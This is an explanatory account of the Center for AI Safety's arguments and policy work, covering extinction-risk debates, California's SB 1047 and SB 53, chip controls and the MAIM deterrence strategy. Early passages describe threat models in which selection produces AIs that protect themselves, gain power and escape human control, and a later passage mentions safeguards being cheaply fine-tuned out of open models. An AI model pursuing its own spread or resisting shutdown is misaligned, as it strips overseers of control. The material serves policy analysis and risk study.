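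Two longer texts from the same year described how the catastrophe might happen, which the statement did not. Hendrycks's "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" started from the biologist Richard Lewontin's view that natural selection operates wherever individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and the fittest spread more successfully. The Center's newsletter applied this to the programs that choose posts for social media. Companies tried different versions, built each generation on the last, and kept the ones that held people's attention, so the programs became more addictive.

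Developers were letting AI systems act by giving chatbots access to the internet and bank accounts. Hendrycks argued that competition favours systems that replace workers over systems that help them, and that a system that protects itself and gains power will tend to outlast one that does not. Over time, he argued, this would produce selfish AIs that put their own spread ahead of human goals.

People do the selecting, which weakens the argument. Dog breeders also choose among varied animals that pass on their traits, and they have mostly bred for obedience. A program that resisted its owner would be a bad product if the owner noticed. The argument is therefore strongest when a harmful trait makes money or stays hidden. The social media example fits the first case, since the companies profited while users were harmed. Extinction would take several further steps, and people could intervene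 at each.

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks", which Hendrycks wrote with Mazeika and Woodside, sorts the dangers into four categories:

- **Malicious use:** people deliberately use AI to do great harm, for example by designing a disease.
- **AI race:** companies or armed forces deploy unsafe systems, or hand over control to them, because they fear falling behind.
- **Organisational risks:** a developer causes a disaster through carelessness or poor safety practices.
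- **Rogue AIs:** people lose control of a system whose goals conflict with theirs.

Only the last of these resembles Bostrom's paperclip story. The others begin with human malice, competition or negligence. The organisational category is close to the older idea of an accident, but on a much larger scale, and raises the same concern as the passage about Boeing in *Unsolved Problems*. *Concrete Problems* had expressly left out malicious use. The four categories answer the charge of vagueness better than the statement could, because each suggests different measures. For example, controls on dangerous biological information would help against malicious use but do little about the last category. The categories do not settle how likely any of these disasters is, which the critics also wanted to know.

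### Did talk of extinction distract from present harm?

The most common objection was that the statement drew attention away from people whom AI was already hurting. The linguist Emily Bender tweeted that people should be concerned about what corporations were doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. In August, she and the sociologist Alex Hanna expanded on this in a Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Their examples included wrongful arrests, growing surveillance, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and criminal justice. They argued that these harms were the real threat and that AI's power to wipe out humanity was imaginary.

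Some mainstream machine learning researchers also wanted to prioritize AI's present risks. In The Conversation's *Let’s focus on AI’s tangible risks*, a group that included Nuria Oliver, Bernhard Schölkopf and Sepp Hochreiter called superhuman AI an even more speculative idea than general AI. They pointed instead to the automated decisions that already affected people on social media and in the job market. Well-known machine learning researchers were on both sides of the dispute, so it was not simply one between engineers and ethicists.

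Hendrycks replied on the day of publication that societies can manage several risks at once: "it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" He added that it would be reckless either to attend only to present harms or to ignore them. The press release also called it crucial to address the harm AI was already doing.

A week later, the Center's one-page post *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* endorsed three policy measures. Two came from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in the AI ethics camp, and the third from the European Union's draft AI Act.

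The first was legal liability. AI Now wanted to stop developers of general-purpose AI from using a standard disclaimer to pass all responsibility to their customers. A victim of misinformation or a biased decision could then seek redress, and developers would have a financial reason to make their systems safe. The second was regulation of a product throughout its development, including its training data. This could reduce bias and protect copyright, and the Center thought it might also prevent systems from learning the wrong goals. The third was human oversight, so that the same person could override an unfair decision before it did harm and shut down a dangerous system.

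In the passage on training data, the Center named "slowing the dangerous pace of AI capabilities research" as another benefit. So in June 2023 it already considered a slower pace desirable, although the statement it had just published did not call for one.

The post shows that the two agendas overlapped, but it was only a page long, and the Center presented these measures as a supplement to its own forthcoming recommendations. The critics complained mostly about emphasis. AI Now itself reproduced part of *Nature*'s editorial on its website, so agreement on three policies had not ended the argument about what people should discuss first.

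The philosopher Huw Price, who had signed the statement, answered the editorial directly in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He asked why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks, and about the connections between them. His title refers to a principle of risk management: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before one can safely ignore it. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, which is a good reason to investigate even a remote possibility. But this figure depends on the probability chosen, and the critics doubted that anyone had a sound basis for choosing one. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise accepted that there was a danger of doomsday and argued that people should talk about present harms too.

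### The experiments on distraction

These replies show that a person can care about both kinds of risk. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether people do care about both after reading about extinction, in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

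One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

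The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction hypothesis were right, the headlines should also have lowered ratings of immediate risks. The table gives the change in those ratings compared with the control group. The adjusted P-value accounts for the large number of tests, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

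| Rating of immediate risks | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 in the first study (adjusted P below 0.01) | +0.12 (adjusted P = 0.22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 in the second study (adjusted P = 0.37) | +0.07 (adjusted P = 0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 in the second study (adjusted P = 0.051) | +0.11 (adjusted P = 0.67) |

Only one of the six changes is in the direction that the critics predicted. It was not quite statistically significant after the adjustment, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. The third study's unadjusted P-value of 0.45 implies a 95% interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a fall of much more than a fifth of a point on the ten-point scale is unlikely. However, that study had no British participants, so it cannot rule out that the earlier fall was real in Britain.

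Participants remained more worried about immediate harms than existential ones throughout. In the third study, whichever headlines they had read, they thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than an existential disaster, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two types of harm about equally.

This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that a few alarming articles make people forget about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a year of such articles, because participants read only five headlines and answered straight away. By 2024, many in the control group had presumably already heard about AI and extinction. The participants were also paid volunteers from a survey website, so the study didn't test how such articles affect people who divide budgets or draft laws.

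Much of the critics' case concerned people responsible for budgets and laws. A minister may worry equally about two problems but have time to legislate on only one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented social and environmental harms less visible.

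*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examined two premises of the political distraction argument: that talk of existential risk makes politicians focus on the future, and that this focus takes something away from present problems. The paper found both largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns had not fallen and in some cases had grown alongside discussion of extinction. This makes a large diversion less plausible, but a smaller one could still have happened, since attention to present harms was growing anyway after the release of ChatGPT and might have grown faster without competition from existential risk.

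## Why did the Center set up a lobbying arm, and what happened to SB 1047?

The Center created its lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, in 2023 because US tax law limits how much a charity may lobby. In 2024 the Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models. The state legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

### Why a charity needed a second organisation

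The Center is a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities, universities and research institutes. Donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, but lobbying may not be a substantial part of the organisation's work. Many charities choose to follow fixed limits instead. They may spend 20% of the first $500,000 of their annual budget on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. A charity with a budget of $5 million could therefore spend $400,000. A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, may lobby for its cause without limit, but its donors can't deduct their gifts.

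The 2023 statement on extinction was not a problem under this rule because it took no position on any bill, but helping a senator write a law and get it passed is lobbying.

Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* dates the organisation to July 2023. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, dates the tax authority's letter on its status to September. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast's *Emergency Pod* that the Center had created it "partially" because policymakers, including the California state senator Scott Wiener, kept getting in touch. The Center wanted an organisation that could do more direct policy work, he said. He added that a 501(c)(3) could not do such work, which slightly overstates the rule.

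Wiener's approach to the Center was probably a smaller part of the reason for setting up the Action Fund than it seems. He first published an intent bill, an outline of what he wanted, which the Center's newsletter reported that September in *The Landscape of US AI Legislation*. Calvin told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation close to effective altruism, that Wiener looked for partners after that. If the July date is right, the Action Fund already existed by then, though Wiener may have spoken to the Center earlier.

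The Center also had a reason to work in California and not only in Washington, because a state law would survive a change of president. President Biden had signed an executive order in 2023 that required companies to share safety test results for powerful models with the government. According to Semafor, the Center and related groups feared that Donald Trump would undo it if he returned to office.

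### Who wrote the bill

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author, and an outside group that helps write and promote it is a sponsor. SB 1047 combined the wishes of three sponsors: the Action Fund, the youth organisation Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that wants the benefits of AI to be widely shared. Calvin said the sponsors gave technical advice and suggested wording, while Wiener and his legislative director made the final decisions. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which told the story from the supporters' side, credits Economic Security with the idea for CalCompute, the bill's proposed public computing cluster for academics and start-ups.

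Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The early version, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) described it, was stricter than the final one and harder to follow. Before training a large model, a developer had to decide whether it could rule out the model having a "hazardous capability", such as helping somebody build a biological weapon. A developer that could rule this out certified so under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most other duties, while any other developer had to adopt safeguards. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would receive the certificates and issue safety standards.

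The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), which supported the bill, also found the arrangement confusing. In June it removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to assess the risks.

### Which models the bill covered

The definition of a covered model determined who had duties under the bill. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model was covered if its training both used more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and required computing power that cost more than $100 million at average market prices. From 2027 a state agency could change the number of operations, but only the legislature could change the $100 million, apart from a yearly adjustment for inflation.

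Suppose a developer rents chips at $2 an hour, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ per hour. Training a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations takes about 139 million chip-hours and costs about $278 million, so the bill covers the model. If a second developer uses the same chips to train a model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, the training takes about 28 million chip-hours and costs about $56 million. That developer has no duties under the bill, however dangerous its model turns out to be. If computing later became three times cheaper, the first developer's training run would cost about $93 million, and the bill would no longer cover a model trained that way.

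According to 80,000 Hours, SB 1047 covered no existing model in August 2024. Calvin said that the largest version of Meta's Llama, which anyone could download, had cost well under $100 million to train.

A separate rule applied to fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. At the prices in the example, a company that spent $50 million on fine-tuning would meet both thresholds. If a start-up spent $2 million, the original developer would remain responsible for taking reasonable care over the start-up's version.

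### What developers would have had to do

The bill was about preventing "critical harm", which it defined as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
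- other harms of comparable severity.

Harm from a biased hiring tool or a wrong diagnosis would not count under this definition, nor would harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The definition focuses on catastrophes, but it includes ones far less severe than extinction. Calvin pointed out that its categories follow those in Biden's executive order.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and be able to shut it down promptly. The shutdown rule covered training and copies that the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test the model, what safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down. It had to publish the protocol, with trade secrets and sensitive details removed, and put senior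 staff in charge of following it.

Before releasing the model, the bill required the developer to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and to keep enough information about the tests for outsiders to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill prohibited the release. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year. The developer also had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model, to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

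SB 1047 would also have required cloud companies to identify any customer who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, find out what the customer was using it for, and be able to shut off that computing power.

The Attorney General would enforce these requirements in court. Developers would have to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in American negligence law, meaning the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. If a violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the model's computing power, and 30% for later violations. The first developer in the example could be fined about $28 million for a first violation and about $83 million for a later one. Courts could also award damages.

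Another clause voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability under the bill onto its customers. In June 2023, the Center had endorsed a similar idea from the AI Now Institute, so the bill included at least one proposal from the AI ethics camp.

SB 1047 would have protected employees from retaliation for telling the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law. It would also have protected contractors, and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks.

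Calvin described the whole bill as a way to turn AI companies' existing promises into legal duties. Companies had promised, first to the White House and later at a summit in Seoul, to test for major risks and take cybersecurity seriously. He called the bill modest because it contained none of the measures that some people in AI safety wanted: licences, tests run by the government, or strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful.

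### What the August amendments removed

Wiener amended the bill ten times. The biggest changes came in August 2024, after comments from companies, academics and people who work on open models. Calvin went through these changes one by one in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

The amendments removed the penalty of perjury and the Frontier Model Division, whose most important tasks went to an existing agency. They also removed fines for violations that had caused neither harm nor an imminent risk, which greatly weakened the Attorney General's power to act early, although a court could still order a developer to stop. Developers now had to take reasonable care instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. The amendments also dropped the explicit mention of deletion and full shutdown as orders a court could make, and the requirement to charge every customer by the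 same public price list.

Other August amendments made the bill stricter. Developers now had to publish their safety protocols and audit reports rather than send them only to the Division. Auditors had to follow binding rules and faced fines if they knowingly misrepresented their findings. The $10 million minimum for fine-tuning was also added in August.

Anthropic had asked for many of the changes. It doubted that California could build a competent new regulator. Calvin conceded that it had some fair points and said the state's budget deficit was another reason not to spend money on one. Opponents gave Wiener little credit for the changes. The newsletter From the New World wrote that the bill had gone from nuking Silicon Valley three times to nuking it twice, and accused him of merely renaming the Division as the Board of Frontier Models. But the Board had been in the bill since June, as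 the Division's supervisor.

### The arguments over the bill

Open models caused the hardest dispute. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can run or alter it. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that developers would have to build in a shutdown switch and answer for uses they could not control. The complaint about the switch did not apply to the bill's final text, but Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, repeated it in an article that Nancy Pelosi cited when she announced her opposition to the bill.

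The complaint about liability for other people's uses was stronger. Calvin imagined Meta finding that a future Llama could easily attack critical infrastructure, training it to refuse such requests and publishing it anyway. Somebody then cheaply removed the safeguard. He thought Meta should bear some responsibility in that case because the misuse was foreseeable. The bill would not have made Meta liable automatically. A court would have asked whether Meta had taken reasonable care and whether its model had materially helped the attacker.

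But developers may find it very hard to take reasonable care with an open model. The Assembly privacy committee noted that OpenAI's models begin to change their behaviour after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (pieces of text). Leaked figures suggested that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. The bill left the original developer responsible for other people's changes until those changes used nearly a third of the computing power needed to train the smallest covered model. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range of changes. Calvin replied that users can also get around the safeguards on closed models. However, a company can correct a closed model after release, while it cannot recall an open one.

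Critics also said the bill would crush start-ups. Taken literally, this objection was weak, because a company that spends $100 million on a single training run can afford to test the result. Calvin estimated that compliance would cost a single-digit percentage of what training cost, which means at most $25 million for the first developer in the example. Companies could not easily avoid the bill by leaving California, because it applied to anyone doing business there. The claim that start-up founders would go to prison was even weaker. It relied on the perjury clause, which applied only to deliberate lies about very expensive models and which Wiener removed.

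Start-ups could still suffer indirectly, because many build on models that Meta and others give away, and they might lose that supply if publishing a model became too risky. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, added that favouring derivatives of big companies' models over new ones would entrench those companies. Calvin accepted that people could object in good faith about open models, but he thought the bill had struck the right balance.

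Critics questioned whether it was right to legislate against a disaster that had not happened. Yann LeCun of Meta dismissed many of the risks as science fiction. Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, said on *The Cognitive Revolution* that there had been no AI Chernobyl, and that regulation after accidents at nuclear plants had in effect outlawed nuclear energy. He thought restricting AI before any accident was worse. He also feared that doctors, lawyers and other protected professions would use a central regulator to keep AI out of their work.

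Calvin answered the charge of speculation by arguing that if the dangers turn out to be imaginary, nothing will go wrong and no company will pay damages. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, objected that testing and audits cost money whether or not the danger is real. Calvin compared the cost to house insurance, which people buy without being certain of a fire. He also argued that legislation takes a year or more, so a government that waits for clear proof will act too late, and may then pass something much harsher. Ball's worry about a central regulator was partly addressed when Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division, although the state could still adjust which models were covered.

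The last big argument was about regulating models by size. Ball compared AI to electricity, noting that no department of electricity supervises its use and that each agency deals with the uses in its own field. The Chamber of Commerce likewise wanted rules for high-risk applications rather than for the technology. On this view, a hospital's regulator should check the hospital's AI, regardless of how much it cost to train.

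Rules for users work well for a faulty diagnosis but, as Astral Codex Ten argued, badly for terrorism. Terrorists do not follow them, so the model's developer is the only party a law can reach. Calvin defended the 10²⁶ figure, which came from Biden's order, as somewhat arbitrary but clear, like a speed limit. It was about ten times the computing power used in the largest publicly known training runs, which made it a reasonable point at which to start being unsure what a model could do. He agreed that dangerous models might fall below it, but he saw no way for a state to stop the spread of a model that cost $10,000 to make.

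### Who supported it, and who opposed it

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and more than 70 academic researchers supported the bill. So did more than 120 employees of leading AI companies, according to *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the sponsors' joint statement after the veto. Opponents included trade associations, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Democratic members of Congress. Pelosi argued, among other things, that AI safety was a job for the federal government. Calvin replied that California had acted on data privacy and green energy while Congress was stalled.

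SB 1047 was a harder test for the AI companies than the 2023 statement. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the statement, but OpenAI and Google opposed the bill, as did Meta, whose leaders had not signed. Anthropic was neutral at first and, after the amendments, said the bill was good on balance. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, praised it. A company can oppose one state's bill and still want federal rules, but SB 1047 required much less than the licences OpenAI's chief executive had called for.

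Three of the biggest AI companies were trying to stop the bill, so the split also counts against the common accusation that it was a plot by big AI companies to keep out competitors.

Opponents also criticized the bill's sponsors. From the New World called the Center "Doomer-backed" and wrote that the bill served only "AI Doom's billionaire donors". In *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*, published online by Pirate Wires, Gorrell (2024) stressed the Center's links to effective altruism and put its grants from Open Philanthropy at around $10 million. He also reported that Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that might profit from the audits. After the 2023 statement, it is hard to dispute that the Center worries about doom. But that description fits its co-sponsor, Economic Security California Action, poorly. Astral Codex Ten, whose author shares the worry, called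 that group a generic progressive nonprofit.

AI ethics organisations were mostly absent from the formal record on SB 1047. The Assembly committee's June 2024 list has 39 supporters, many of them AI safety groups and small technology companies. The AI Now Institute is not listed as a supporter or an opponent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, two digital rights groups whose concerns overlap with those of the ethics camp, registered as "support if amended". The committee quoted the AI principles of TechEquity, a group concerned with technology's effect on housing and work, but did not list TechEquity as taking a position.

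Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the power of big technology companies, later organised a petition supporting the bill that gathered over 7,000 signatures. The sponsors' September list of supporters includes the National Organization for Women, the Latino Community Foundation and several large unions, among them the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The socialist magazine Jacobin described the fight as one between capitalism and humanity, and argued that people did not have to choose between addressing present harms and existential ones.

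Ball claimed that some of the bill's supporters dismissed catastrophic risk and backed it because they disliked AI in general. He warned AI safety advocates against a permanent alliance with unions and technology ethics activists, which he thought would turn a mostly pro-technology movement into an anti-AI one. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, was more open to such an alliance. He thought the left had seen people like him as stooges of the technology companies, and that fighting those companies over SB 1047 had shown that they were not.

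### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. The Assembly passed the amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the amendments the next day by 30 to 9. Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine while the bill became weaker. Calvin noticed the same pattern outside the legislature and suspected that opponents cared less about the bill's details than about stopping a first step that other states might follow.

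The public seemed to favour the bill, though the level of support depended on the question asked. The sponsors cited 77% support among California voters. Supporters and opponents agreed on the wording of another poll, which found 62% for the bill and 25% against, according to Astral Codex Ten.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) was the size threshold. He wrote that regulating only the most expensive models could create a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a model. It would impose strict standards on a large system even for basic tasks, but not on a small one that made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are developing.

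Newsom rejected some of the opponents' other arguments. He agreed that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe, and wrote that California might well have to act alone if Congress did nothing. He also said he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days.

Supporters thought these reasons incoherent. Wiener complained that Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the governor's office could have raised its concerns while the text could still be changed. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone really opposed the bill for exempting small models, since opponents had spent months demanding that exemption. It suspected that wealthy investors close to Newsom, particularly his donor Ron Conway, had persuaded him. That is a guess about motive, and the blog's account came from anonymous supporters of the bill.

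Newsom was nevertheless right that the bill's failure to cover small models was a weakness, and Calvin had called the same criticism fair a month earlier. It was a better reason to add a second law than to veto this one, since the veto left large models uncovered too. His point about use better explains the veto. Like Ball and the Chamber of Commerce, he preferred to regulate applications, and the bills he had just signed did that. But those bills did not address the case that mattered most to the Action Fund, in which somebody uses a general model to make a weapon.

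### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, including Li, to propose a policy for the most advanced models. The group reported in June 2025. Wiener had already introduced SB 53, a bill to protect whistleblowers and set up CalCompute, and he then added transparency rules based on the group's recommendations. The Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 7 (California Legislature, 2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the Office of the Governor of California praised the law for building public trust while still encouraging innovation.

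The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 much narrower than its predecessor, SB 1047. SB 53 relies on transparency. It requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks but sets no standard for how well they must do so.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the fullest duties | Those whose model used over 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train | Those whose model used over 10²⁶ operations and whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
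| Harm in question | Mass casualties or, in most cases, at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
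| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of computing power, 30% for later violations | $1 million |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors, and some advisers | Employees who work on safety risks |
| CalCompute | Yes | Yes |

Most of what SB 53 kept from SB 1047 concerns disclosure. It requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and it lets employees report safety concerns. An early draft of SB 53 also required audits starting in 2030, but Wiener dropped them to satisfy opponents. The fines were reduced the most. The first developer in the earlier example risked about $28 million for a first violation under SB 1047 and risks at most $1 million under SB 53.

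SB 53 kept the 10²⁶ threshold, despite Newsom's objection to measuring danger by computing power, and it kept the exclusive focus on catastrophe. It changed the burden on companies, which suggests that the burden had mattered more to the veto than the threshold did. SB 53 also had broader support from the start. Its backers included Anthropic, Oakland Privacy and TechEquity's lobbying arm. New York and Illinois have since passed AI safety laws, according to a 2026 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

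The Action Fund did not sponsor SB 53. Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action, which had both sponsored SB 1047, sponsored the new bill too, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Action Fund as the third sponsor. Calvin had moved from the Action Fund to Encode, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Nathan Calvin* calls him a central figure behind the new law. The Action Fund therefore influenced the law mostly indirectly, through the text of SB 1047 and a former staff member.

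## How have the Center's policy demands changed since 2023?

In 2023 the Center asked the US government to license the makers of the most powerful AI models. Two years later the Action Fund mainly sought controls on AI chips, citing American leadership and national security. In November 2026 Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs.

### Licences and promises

The Center made its case for licences to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department. The agency had asked the public how to govern AI and received more than 1,400 responses. The Center argued that a licensing system could relieve the competitive pressure on companies to race ahead and cut corners on safety, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #12*.

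Only the few "frontier" systems of the day, such as GPT-4, would have needed a licence. Before training one, a company might have had to improve its security against theft and plan for accidents. It might also have had to show that the finished model was safe, as a drug maker must before the Food and Drug Administration approves a medicine. The Center and Altman agreed on this point.

That July, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their systems for dangerous capabilities and share information about risks. The promises were not binding and covered only models more capable than the existing ones. The Center strongly supported them in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, and in *AI Safety Newsletter #16* it described them as a precedent for binding law. SB 1047 would have been such a law, but it did not require licences,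 so no agency could have refused a company permission in advance.

### Chips and national security

In Washington, the Action Fund dropped the language of the extinction statement. It says it works for policies that maintain US leadership in AI and protect against AI-related threats to national security.

*Action Fund Policy Priorities* starts with chip factories. American AI depends almost entirely on factories in Taiwan, so a Chinese invasion could cripple it while China's own production continued. The Action Fund therefore wanted federal money for chip making, immigration reform to keep skilled workers, and faster permits. It also wanted a registry of the most advanced chips, and geofencing, which disables chips in countries that aren't allowed to have them. A few items, such as whistleblower protection, resemble parts of SB 1047.

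In March 2025 the new Trump administration was collecting ideas for an AI Action Plan. *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI* summarises the Action Fund's proposals, which included location checks for chips, stronger reporting requirements for developers, and offensive cyber capabilities to deter rivals from dangerous AI projects. The Action Fund also suggested that the government's AI Safety Institute, the testing body since renamed CAISI, might concentrate on enforcing export controls. It wanted licences for exporting chips, whereas the Center had wanted them for training models in 2023.

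Three of the six statements that the Action Fund posted between March 2025 and March 2026 are about one bill, the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on chips. *Center for AI Safety Action Fund Endorses the Chip Security Act* gives smuggling as the reason, citing an estimate that 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5–7 billion, ended up in China in 2024.

Such a check can work by timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip smuggled from Singapore to Beijing, some 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least about 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. The Action Fund stressed that the bill does not require a kill switch. The bill was therefore milder than the Action Fund's own list,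 which also included geofencing, in effect a kill switch for smuggled chips.

All this was hard to reconcile with the Center's earlier statements. In 2023 Hendrycks had listed the AI race among four sources of catastrophe, and the Center's newsletter had criticised Microsoft's chief executive for celebrating that race. Now the Action Fund wanted America to "stay ahead in the race to build a world-changing technology". A month later it joined a campaign to make American science ten times faster by 2030, as it announced in *Joining the ASAP Coalition*.

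The Action Fund explained this by saying that economic security is part of national security. The audience probably mattered too, since Hendrycks had been tailoring his arguments to his readers since 2021. Republicans controlled the White House and Congress, and both parties were receptive to warnings about China. The Action Fund thanked three Republican and two Democratic lawmakers for the chip bill.

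### "Superintelligence Strategy"

"Superintelligence Strategy", published in March 2025, sets out the theory behind these requests. Hendrycks wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Superintelligence here means AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The Action Fund's director, Varun Krovi, described the paper as "a call to action" in his *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*.

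Two parts of the strategy are fairly conventional. Non-proliferation means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors by guarding chips and models. Competitiveness means making chips at home and writing a legal framework for AI agents. The third is deterring rivals by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang named it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed.

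If the United States were about to build superintelligence and China were not, China would have reason to stop the project whether or not the Americans could control it. With control, the Americans might be able to design weapons that make China's nuclear arsenal useless, and if they lost control, China would be in danger along with everyone else. An American promise of peaceful use wouldn't reassure China. A lead of a few months might not matter much with ordinary technology, but it could become decisive with recursive self-improvement, I. J. Good's idea of machines designing better machines.

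China would also have the means to sabotage an American attempt to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the most advanced AI needs data centres too large and hot to bury easily, that most companies guard their secrets poorly, and that the supply chain for chips is fragile. China could start with a cyberattack that spoils a training run, then physically damage facilities if that failed. If Washington expects this, rushing to build superintelligence looks unwise, and Beijing is deterred for the same reason. Both governments might then prefer to inspect each other's data centres under an agreement.

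Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose. A nuclear power threatens to strike back after an attack, whereas MAIM is a threat to strike first. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

### Would the threat deter anyone?

Three researchers at the think tank RAND responded within days. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubted that the threat would stop a determined country, because halting its programme would cost it much the same as having the programme sabotaged. A little algebra shows why this matters. Let V be what the country expects to gain from superintelligence, and p the chance that sabotage stops it. If sabotage leaves the country no worse off than giving up would, then racing is better than giving up by

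(1 − p) × V

which is positive unless sabotage is certain to work. To deter the country, sabotage must inflict some extra loss L, so that p × L is greater than (1 − p) × V. If sabotage works four times in five, L has to be more than a quarter of V. The prize here is domination of the world, so the extra loss would have to be enormous, and a threat that large could itself start a war.

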